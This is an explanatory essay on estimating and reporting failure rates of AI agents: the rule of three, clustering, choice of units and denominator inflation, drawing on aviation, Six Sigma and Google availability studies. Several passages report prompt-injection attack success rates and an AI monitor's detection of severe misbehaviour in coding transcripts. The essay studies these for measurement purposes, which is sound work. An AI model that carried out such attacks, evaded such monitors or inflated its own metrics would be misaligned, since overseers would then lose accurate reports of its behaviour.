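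Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is easier to apply, because it doesn't depend on a probability. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, similarly advises against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. He discusses a public challenge to extract a secret from an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6, in which about 6,000 attempts failed. He considers that a sign of real progress, but not enough to change his advice.

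## Working out how much testing each unit requires

Suppose 6,000 attempts to extract a secret all fail, and the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. By the rule of three, the success rate is probably below one in 2,000, though this doesn't prove that the secret is safe. By the same rule, a bank that needs the rate to be below one in 100,000 would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

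### The rule of three

If a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier a clean record would be. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

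If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives exact limits of 13.9% after 20 failure-free trials and 5.8% after 50, where the rule gives 15% and 6%. The rule also works for time, so T hours without a failure give a limit of 3/T per hour. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

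Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, it might still affect up to one patient in 1,000. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, medical journals have discussed the rule since 1975 and regulators require it.

The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. An agent with no failures in 150,000 tasks might fail once in 50,000 tasks, once in a billion or never. A test that allows no failures also rejects many systems that meet the limit. An agent whose true failure rate is half the limit passes 22% of the time, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. A developer can decide in advance to allow one or two failures, but the test must be longer, because the 3 in the rule rises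 to 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two.

### What each target would cost

The customer-service agent in the running example reads about 63,600 tokens per task and writes 7,200. Prices differ widely between models, so suppose the company pays $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A task then costs about 20 cents. The table shows how many tasks the agent would have to complete without a failure to support each target with 95% confidence:

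| Target | Tasks without a failure | Time with one copy | Time with 10,000 copies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes | $6,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 tasks | 150,000 | 1.7 years | 90 minutes | $30,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ per token | 417,000 | 4.8 years | 4 hours | $83,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ per human-equivalent hour | 40 million | 460 years | 17 days | $8 million |
| 10⁻⁷ per wall-clock hour | 300 million | 3,400 years | 4 months | $60 million |
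| 10⁻⁹ per wall-clock hour | 30 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years | $6 billion |

The first row assumes that every test task contains one demand, such as a customer reporting a gas leak. If the company used ordinary tasks instead, and only one in 200 contained such a report, it would need six million tasks.

Two of the targets are 10⁻⁹, one per hour and the other per token. The agent writes 72,000 tokens an hour, so testing for the hourly target takes 72,000 times as many tasks as testing for the per-token target. The per-token target requires less testing because it is more lenient, allowing a failure in one task in about 139,000.

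### Why testing could not show 10⁻⁹ per hour

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour was too strict to verify by testing long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an even stricter requirement, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

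They also converted the requirement into a rate per input. If the software receives ten inputs a second, it receives 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, so it can fail on no more than 2.8×10⁻¹⁵ of them. The expected time until the first failure in testing is:

test time = time to test one input × inputs per mission ÷ allowed chance of failure per mission

If testing an input always takes a tenth of a second, the testing time required falls from 1.14 million years for software that receives ten inputs a second to 32 years for software that receives one an hour, and to 16 days for software that receives one a month. Butler and Finelli considered these figures optimistic because software that receives inputs less often usually takes longer to process each one, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

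Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking how long a system that has never failed will keep working. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the system, their answer is:

chance of running another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, for example, it has only about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. To have an even chance of a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. An observer who starts out confident needs less testing, but most of their final confidence then comes from their initial opinion.

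Fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which engineers repaired each fault they found. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Backups don't avoid the need for long tests either, unless engineers can show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together about 3×10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. But if the true rate of joint failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal one.

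### Running copies in parallel

An AI company can test for more hours than Butler and Finelli's testers could, because it can start another copy of a model whenever it has a free computer. With a million copies, the 3 billion hours needed for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about four months. The limits are then money, realistic inputs and reliable grading.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) foresaw this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper. They wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts were now whether the test set-up was realistic and whether testers could trust the program that judged the answers. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what tests could show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

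If the test must use real tasks, calendar time again limits it, because those tasks take time to arrive. The customer-service agent receives 200,000 a day, so collecting 150,000 takes less than a day, but collecting the 300 million needed to support a failure rate limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes more than four years. The company could instead use another model to simulate customers. But if one real task in 1,000 is of a kind that the simulated customers never bring, the agent could fail on all of those and still pass. The test would then support a limit of only about 10⁻³ per task, far above the target of 10⁻⁸, however many times the company ran it.

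Goldman and Tsotsos argue that larger test sets cannot fix this problem, but they accept some samples as close to random. For example, a hospital could test an image classifier on every X-ray it took in a year, provided its X-rays change little from year to year. A company can similarly draw tasks at random from its own logs. Those tasks represent only its current customers and products, so it would need a new sample before using the agent for something else.

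Grading can cost more than running the agent. If a person takes five minutes to check a task and earns $40 an hour, checking 150,000 tasks costs $500,000, compared with $30,000 for running the agent. Checking 300 million tasks would take 25 million hours.

An automated grader is much cheaper, but it will miss some failures. If it catches a share s of them, the limit after n tasks with no detected failures is:

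upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

If a grader catches only 60% of failures, 150,000 tasks with no detected failures are evidence that the failure rate is below one in 30,000, rather than one in 50,000. The company needs real failures to measure s, the share the grader catches, because planted errors may be easier to spot. But a good agent produces few real failures. False alarms are less of a problem. If the grader wrongly flags one task in 10,000, people would have to check 30,000 of the 300 million tasks, which would take 2,500 hours.

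### Why counting tokens adds no evidence

Suppose a developer tests the agent on 100 tasks, during which it writes 720,000 tokens, and sees no failures. The rule of three gives a limit of 3% per task and seems to give one of 4.2×10⁻⁶ per token. The two limits agree, because the agent writes an average of 7,200 tokens per task and 4.2×10⁻⁶ × 7,200 is about 3%, but the per-token limit looks like much stronger evidence.

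The limit per token becomes misleading when the developer uses it for other work. For a 72-token reply, it implies a failure rate of no more than 0.03%. The test can't establish a rate that low if the agent's failures come from misunderstanding what the customer wants, because its 720,000 tokens came from only 100 customers' problems. Such a misunderstanding can happen however short the reply is.

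A 7,200-token task is therefore one independent trial, or a few if it contains unrelated jobs, such as a refund and a change of address. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treats even whole tasks as independent only if each one starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. It excludes long conversations and agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

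### The design effect

Queries in one conversation are usually neither fully independent nor identical. Statisticians measure the loss of evidence with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of queries per conversation and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same conversation. If failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second query in a conversation fails given that the first one did. Dividing the total number of queries by the design effect gives the number of independent queries that would be equally informative.

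Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 3,000 conversations of 20 queries each and finds no failures in the 60,000 queries. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the test is worth about 9,000 independent queries:

| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent independent queries | Upper limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 5×10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 20,700 | 1.4×10⁻⁴ |
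| 0.3 | 6.7 | 9,000 | 3.3×10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 20 | 3,000 | 10⁻³ |

The same formula applies when a developer runs each test task several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two reasons why an agent's measured success rate varies: tasks differ in difficulty, and the agent may do the same task well one time and badly the next. For M tasks with m runs each, their result is equivalent to:

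variance = [τ² + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²) ÷ m] ÷ M

In this formula, μ is the average chance of success and τ² is the variance of that chance between tasks. If we set ρ = τ² ÷ [μ(1 − μ)], the right-hand side becomes the design effect multiplied by μ(1 − μ) ÷ (Mm), which is the variance for independent runs.

In one of their examples, an agent has a 20% chance of success on three-quarters of tasks and an 80% chance on the rest. That makes μ 0.35, τ² 0.0675 and ρ about 0.3. If a developer ran 100 such tasks 20 times each, the 2,000 runs would provide about as much information as 300 runs, each on a different task. Even a million runs of each task would be equivalent to only about 330, because extra runs do not reduce τ². Running a new task therefore adds much more information than repeating an old one.

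The design effect is only an approximation when a test finds no failures, because it describes how much a measured rate varies between samples, while the rule of three depends on the chance of seeing no failures. The developer also can't estimate ρ from such a test, so they have to use earlier failures or guess.

### Testing in the largest unit that clusters

A developer can avoid guessing ρ by testing in the largest unit within which failures cluster, then converting the result to a smaller unit. In the chatbot example, 3,000 conversations without a failure give a limit of one failed conversation in 1,000, whatever the correlation between queries. To convert this to a limit per query, the developer needs only the average number of failed queries in a failed conversation. If that number is 6.7, the limit is 10⁻³ × 6.7 ÷ 20, or 3.3×10⁻⁴ per query. If the developer doesn't know it, the safe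 assumption is that all 20 fail.

Sometimes the largest unit is a day, as with the software fault that makes the customer-service agent fail 40 customers at once on one day in ten. If the company tests 200,000 tasks in one day, it has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 1.5×10⁻⁵ per task, which is below the true rate of 2×10⁻⁵. The company would have to spread its tests over 29 days to have a 95% chance of catching the fault, and running more copies of the agent on the same day would not reduce that number.

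Published test counts often leave the number of independent trials unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares published safety results from several companies. OpenAI reported repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google counted tasks with 5 to 30 attempts each. The paper warns against treating these counts as independent trials. It adds that a reported rate of 0% doesn't establish that there were no failures unless the company also gives the number of trials and how it rounded, because four failures in 10,000 runs would round to 0.0%.

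Results from testing the stages of a job separately are even harder to convert. Developers sometimes test whether an agent could do a dangerous job by starting it at each stage and counting how often it gets through. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a job with four stages where the agent fails all ten attempts at each. They calculate how many attempts the agent could then make in real use with its chance of finishing the job staying at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each attempt is one try at one stage, not a complete run. The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if it keeps its progress.

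### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some researchers try to estimate rare failures from more common ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, including queries the model nearly always refused. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, so they fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will send.

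Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated rare failure rates by first making the failures more common. They took a model that further training had made safer and adjusted its word probabilities to reverse that training's effect, going past the original model until failures were frequent. They then measured the failure rate and how quickly it was changing, and extrapolated back to the safer model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, at rates down to about 10⁻⁵. Each set of estimates needed about 1,000 graded answers, while direct counting can need hundreds of thousands.

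The test covered one small model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. One of the method's worst estimates, for one of the rarest failures, was about an eighth of the true rate. An alternative method, which reweights the failures of the adjusted model, gave an estimate of about 1/75 of the true rate on another task because that model never produced the same failing programs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a similar problem at rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where some methods estimate the rate as exactly zero because they never find an input that causes the failure.

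These methods can help a developer find rare failures and compare two versions of a model. A developer cannot yet use them to show that a model meets a target such as 10⁻⁸ failures per task, which is a thousand times lower than the rates at which Reichherzer and colleagues could check their estimates.

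## Comparing systems and reporting the result

Even if two agents have been tested long enough to measure their failure rates precisely, the choice of unit can change which agent has the lower rate.

### Two agents that swap places

In this invented example, system A writes 4,000 tokens per task, takes two minutes and fails once in 1,000 tasks. System B writes 500 tokens, takes 15 seconds and fails once in 2,000 tasks.

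| Unit | System A | System B | Lower failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 10⁻³ | 5×10⁻⁴ | B |
| Token | 2.5×10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | A |
| Wall-clock hour | 0.03 | 0.12 | A |

A regulator would approve A and reject B if the limit were 5×10⁻⁷ failures per token, but would do the reverse if the limit were one failure in 1,500 tasks.

The ranking reverses because A writes eight times as many tokens per task as B but fails only twice as often per task, so its failure rate per token is a quarter of B's. If A wrote 900 tokens per task, less than twice as many as B, B would have the lower failure rate both per task and per token.

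For most buyers, B is the better system. A customer with a million tasks would suffer 1,000 failures with A and 500 with B, and A's extra tokens and minutes would not make up for the difference. B looks worse per hour only because it finishes eight times as many tasks in that time. The hourly rate would still matter to a supervisor who watches one copy and steps in whenever it fails, because B would need help about once in an eight-hour shift and A about once in four shifts.

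The ranking of real models can reverse in the same way. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If the remaining percentage for each model represents failed tasks, Astra failed 20% less often per task but 50% more often per hour. The higher hourly rate is not a reason to prefer Sol, because it results from Astra spending less time on each task.

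As with GPT-5.4, counting errors per claim instead of per response can make an improvement look larger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it makes more claims per response. If "23% more likely to be correct" means 23% fewer false claims, and errors are independent, about a quarter more claims per response would account for the difference. The 23% figure is the right one for a reader who wants all those claims, but someone who asked a single question and got a longer answer is hardly better off.

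### Inflated denominators

A company can lower its failure rate without preventing any failures if it increases the amount of use it divides by. The customer-service agent has four serious failures a day in every row of this table:

| Change | Unit | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes twice as many tokens per task | Token | 2.8×10⁻⁹ | 1.4×10⁻⁹ |
| The company keeps 2,500 copies switched on, though only about 830 are busy, and counts all their hours | Wall-clock hour | 2×10⁻⁴ | 6.7×10⁻⁵ |
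| The software adds a trivial status check after every query | Query | 1.7×10⁻⁶ | 8.3×10⁻⁷ |
| The log records each task as four smaller ones | Task | 2×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁶ |

Any of these changes can be honest. Customers might like longer explanations, and spare copies help when demand rises suddenly. But a reader who sees only the rate can't tell such a change from an improvement in safety. Publishing the average number of tokens, queries and minutes per task would expose the first three changes. The fourth is harder to spot because it alters the task itself, but it would make the number of tasks per customer jump.

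Verbosity can also raise a score that has no denominator. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for answers shorter than that. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, had the highest score of five models before this adjustment (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9).

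OpenAI calculated the size of the deduction by running several models at different levels of verbosity. A developer could do the same for failure rates by running an agent on the same tasks with instructions to be brief and then to be thorough, and checking whether failures per task change. If they stay the same, the extra tokens can be treated as padding when measuring the failure rate.

### Six Sigma's dispute over opportunities

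Manufacturers have argued about denominators for decades. Six Sigma is a method of quality control, and Weltman and Swink give its usual standard as no more than 3.4 defects per million opportunities. An opportunity is a chance for something to go wrong, and practitioners disagree about how to count opportunities.

In a column on the quality-control site iSixSigma, Mikel Harry calls abusing the choice of denominator "denominator management". His example is a resistor with two leads, each soldered to a circuit board. One lead passes a pull test and the other fails. Harry counts each lead as one opportunity for a defect, so the defect rate is 1/2. A manager could instead count the solder on the top and bottom of the board separately, which makes four opportunities and a rate of 1/4. Adding the two leads and the two holes would make eight opportunities and a rate of 1/8, a quarter of the original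 rate for the same failed connection.

A company that judged groups by errors per finished item would reward people for choosing easy work, which is a good reason to count opportunities for error instead. iSixSigma's *Six Sigma Opportunity Counting* imagines two managers, Herman and Gary. Herman's group matches invoices to purchase orders and gets about 5% of its work wrong. Gary's group compiles complicated reports for government agencies and has to redo about 20%, but it makes a tenth as many errors per opportunity as Herman's. This implies that each report contains about 40 times as many opportunities as an invoice.

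Even the experts' rule for what to count doesn't work for every product. On the article's reading of his book, Harry counts only things that somebody tests or inspects as opportunities for defects. But Motorola's best-known example of Six Sigma was a line of pagers that it shipped without any test or inspection, so by that rule the pagers had no opportunities for defects and no defect rate.

Harry's treatment of the resistor suggests that a better rule is to count the independent ways the product can fail its user. A payment qualifies, but a token rarely does, for the same reason that the top and bottom of one solder joint don't count separately. The choice of unit determines whether the customer-service agent meets the Six Sigma standard. Its rate of 20 serious failures per million tasks is too high, but its rate of 1.7 per million queries is within the limit.

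### One service with three availability scores

*Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) compares three measures of availability for G Suite, Google's email and office software: the share of minutes without a known outage, the share of requests that succeed, and the share of users' active time during which the service worked for them.

Availability measured by time can differ widely from availability measured by requests. Suppose a service is down for three hours and then up for three. By time, its availability is 50%. If people send 100 requests an hour while it works, but only 20 an hour during the outage to check whether it is back, 300 of 360 requests succeed and availability by requests is 83%. If software retries failed requests automatically and sends 1,000 an hour during the outage, 300 of 3,300 succeed and availability by requests is 9%.

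A score based on time ignores how many people need the service at a given moment. It also requires somebody to decide when a partly broken service counts as down. G Suite's contract with customers set that threshold at an error rate of 5%, so a rate of 5.1% counted the same as one of 99%.

Google's third score, user-uptime, uses each person's own requests to test the service. The time between one request and the person's next counts as uptime if the first request succeeded and as downtime if it failed. Long gaps count as neither, because people who aren't using the service can't tell whether it works. For Gmail the limit is 30 minutes, since 99% of gaps are shorter than that.

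In one set of Google's records, 1% of users generated 62% of all events, so the success rate by request mostly reflected those users' experience. If 1% of requests failed for those heavy users and 0.1% for everybody else, the failure rate would be 0.66% by request but 0.11% if each user counted equally. In another case, third-party software could not handle a few users' large mailboxes and kept retrying. This lowered the success rate by request for a customer with more than 100,000 users, although the fault affected only a handful of them and they could still read their email.

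If most of a customer-service agent's tasks come from one large business, the failure rate per task mainly measures failures for that business. The AI company should also report the share of customers affected.

Hauer and colleagues also found that a monthly average doesn't show how failures cluster. They therefore calculate availability for the worst window of each length, from a minute up to the whole period. One service was available 99.991% of the time over a quarter, but only 92% during an episode of about two hours. Two other services, Drive and Hangouts, had the same availability over a month, but most of Hangouts' downtime came from one four-hour episode, while Drive had many short ones. Engineers would need to prevent a repeat of the single episode at Hangouts, but find a fault that is always present at Drive.

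User-uptime still depends on judgement. Google took about a year to introduce it across G Suite, and spent most of that time deciding which operations to include and whether users would notice if those operations failed. The engineers also kept the score based on requests. During one long problem with Drive, the two scores began to diverge on day 18, which led the engineers to discover that an attempted repair had introduced a second fault. With either score alone, the two faults would have looked like a single continuing problem.

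### Success on every run

A customer who gives an agent the same kind of job every day needs it to succeed every time. Researchers measure this by running each task k times and counting the tasks on which every run succeeds. They often also publish the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeds, which makes the agent look better.

As with repeated attacks, the number of runs can change which agent looks better. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of completing any task on each run, while another always completes the same 85% of tasks and never completes the rest. The first does better on a single run. But if each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds on all five runs for 59% of tasks, and the second for 85%. The second agent is also easier to work with, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

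Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two tests. One test had 165 general research tasks. The other had 26 customer-service tasks for an airline, after the researchers removed 24 that contained errors. The models solved substantially more tasks at least once than they solved every time.

A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed, and the overall score is the average across all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first version of the formula gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree, a mistake that readers spotted. With the corrected formula, a task that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36.

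Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the latest results. Its overall reliability score averages three things: consistency, resistance to faults and rewording, and how well an agent predicts its own success. These are three of the 15 agents:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Reliability | Consistency of outcomes | Tasks without a rule violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 98% |
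| Completes the most tasks | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 99% |
| Least reliable | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 67% |

The researchers conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On the research tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Both are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the finding may not hold for the newest models.

The reliability score is also a poor substitute for a failure rate. The weakest agent in the table completes one task in six, yet its outcomes are almost as consistent as the best agents', because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent. The score has no unit of exposure, so nobody can compare a score of 0.87 with an engineering target or use it to predict how many customers an agent will harm.

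The last column is closer to a failure rate. Even the agent that completes the most tasks breaks a rule in about one task in 100. The most common violation across the models is charging or refunding the wrong amount. A language model judged the violations, which adds some uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues leave this measure out of the overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

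In their results, the agents' use of resources such as time, money and calls to the model varied considerably between runs of the same task. The typical variation was between about 20% and 40% of the average, according to the tracker's scores. A developer who converts tasks into tokens or minutes therefore has to allow for this variation as well as for differences between tasks.

### How many tasks in a row

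Another way to compare systems is by how many tasks each will probably complete before its first failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimated this for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from the models' results on two coding tests and two reading tests. They plotted the expected chance that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure, which is roughly pⁿ if it completes each task with probability p.

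For a single task, the four models had expected reliabilities between about 0.80 and 0.87. The curves then fall steeply towards zero. The ends of that range show what happens:

| Tasks in a row | p = 0.80 | p = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 87% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |
| 20 | 1% | 6% |

The better model is less than 10% more likely to succeed on one task, but more than twice as likely to complete ten in a row. A buyer who needs long unbroken runs should therefore pay more for a small improvement than a buyer who checks every answer. The uncertainty in the estimates also grows at first as runs get longer, and is widest at a few tasks. It shrinks after that only because every model is almost certain to have failed by then.

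The shape of the curves is more trustworthy than the ranking of the models. The paper ranks GPT-4o second, with a reliability of at least 0.80 on one task, but applying the paper's weights to its table of test results gives GPT-4o only about 0.68.

GPT-4o's position also depends heavily on the operational profile. It answered 91% of questions correctly in one reading test and 55% in the other. If the harder test's share of the reading tasks rises from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's success rate falls from 87% to 59%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's falls only from 89% to 85%.

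### A reporting record

A failure rate published by itself can change without readers knowing why. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which became 2% within about three hours. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time, so Astra's advantage grew from 66% fewer hallucinations to 79% fewer. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of the models' performance. A reader with only the percentages could not tell whether the definition, the sample or the grading had changed.

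A company can avoid this confusion by publishing a short record with each rate. Here is one for the customer-service agent, with invented details for a month of 30 days:

| Line of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | An action or omission that does real harm to the customer; found through complaints or a daily audit, and confirmed by two reviewers |
| Primary unit and reason | Agent task, because twice as many customer problems would bring about twice the harm |
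| Exposure counted | 6 million tasks, including abandoned ones; 10% were refund requests |
| Failures | 120, or one in 50,000 tasks |
| 95% interval | 77 to 163 failures, or one in 78,000 to one in 37,000 tasks |
| Clustering | 84 incidents: 80 with one failure each, and four software faults with ten each |
| Conversion factors per task, with the range for the middle 90% of tasks | 12 queries (4–30); 7,200 tokens (1,500–20,000); 6 minutes of running time (1–18); 45 minutes of human work (10–120) |
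| Total per year | About 1,460 failures in 73 million tasks (940–1,980) |

The interval takes the clustering into account. If incidents are independent, the standard error of the number of failures is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared incident sizes:

√(80 × 1² + 4 × 10²) = √480 ≈ 22 failures

The standard error is about 22 failures, so the 95% interval extends about 44 on either side of 120. If the company had treated all 120 failures as independent, the standard error would have been √120, or about 11, and the interval half as wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from the four software faults, because the company might have had one such fault that month, or eight.

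The ranges for the conversion factors warn readers against applying the averages to much shorter or longer tasks.

The yearly total is the hardest figure to manipulate. Longer answers, idle copies, extra queries and split tasks all leave it at 1,460. But it rises as the company wins customers, so readers need the rate as well.

Some companies will object that the record reveals how much business they do. Hauer and colleagues rescaled the availability data in their graphs because Google considers the real figures proprietary. A company with this concern could instead publish the number of tasks in an audited sample and give the yearly total to a regulator in confidence.

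### The record beside a system card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra already reports several items of the record for its simulation of past coding tasks: the failure definition (severity 3 or higher), the exposure (54,218 final turns) and the count (34 flags for Astra). A reader can use these to calculate an interval for the failure rate, which runs from one in 2,300 final turns to one in 1,100 if the flags are independent.

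The remaining lines cannot be filled in from those counts alone. Replaying one turn per task prevents a single task from producing several flags, but flags from different tasks in the same project could still share a cause. To convert the rate from final turns to whole tasks, a reader would need the number of turns per task and some evidence about how the hazard changes from turn to turn. A yearly total for customers would be unjustified, because OpenAI warns that its staff's use differs from outside use and that the results do not directly measure safety in outside use.

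The count also depends on how many failures the monitor misses. For an earlier version of this test, OpenAI ran its monitor on 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as severity 3, and it caught 97.6% of them over repeated trials. On 63 borderline transcripts, it gave a rating of 3 or higher only 69% of the time. The count therefore depends more on how a failure is defined than on the monitor's mistakes on clear cases, and a record should include how reviewers treat borderline ones.

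Readers can draw the wrong conclusion when they compare rates without their records. The same earlier test found severity-3 behaviour in 0.01% of cases for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.063% at severity 3 or higher for Astra. These rates are not comparable because the two tests started from different samples of staff use, collected while people were working with different models. The difference between the two system cards therefore does not show that Astra, the newer model, misbehaves six times as often.

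Results from different companies are comparable when an outside tester supplies both the test and the unit. Gray Swan's prompt injections succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases within 15 attempts. Gray Swan also tested OpenAI's Astra, with its safeguards on, using nearly the same number of attacks. It estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for Sol. The two lists of attacks may not match exactly, but small differences are unlikely to explain the eightfold gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra.
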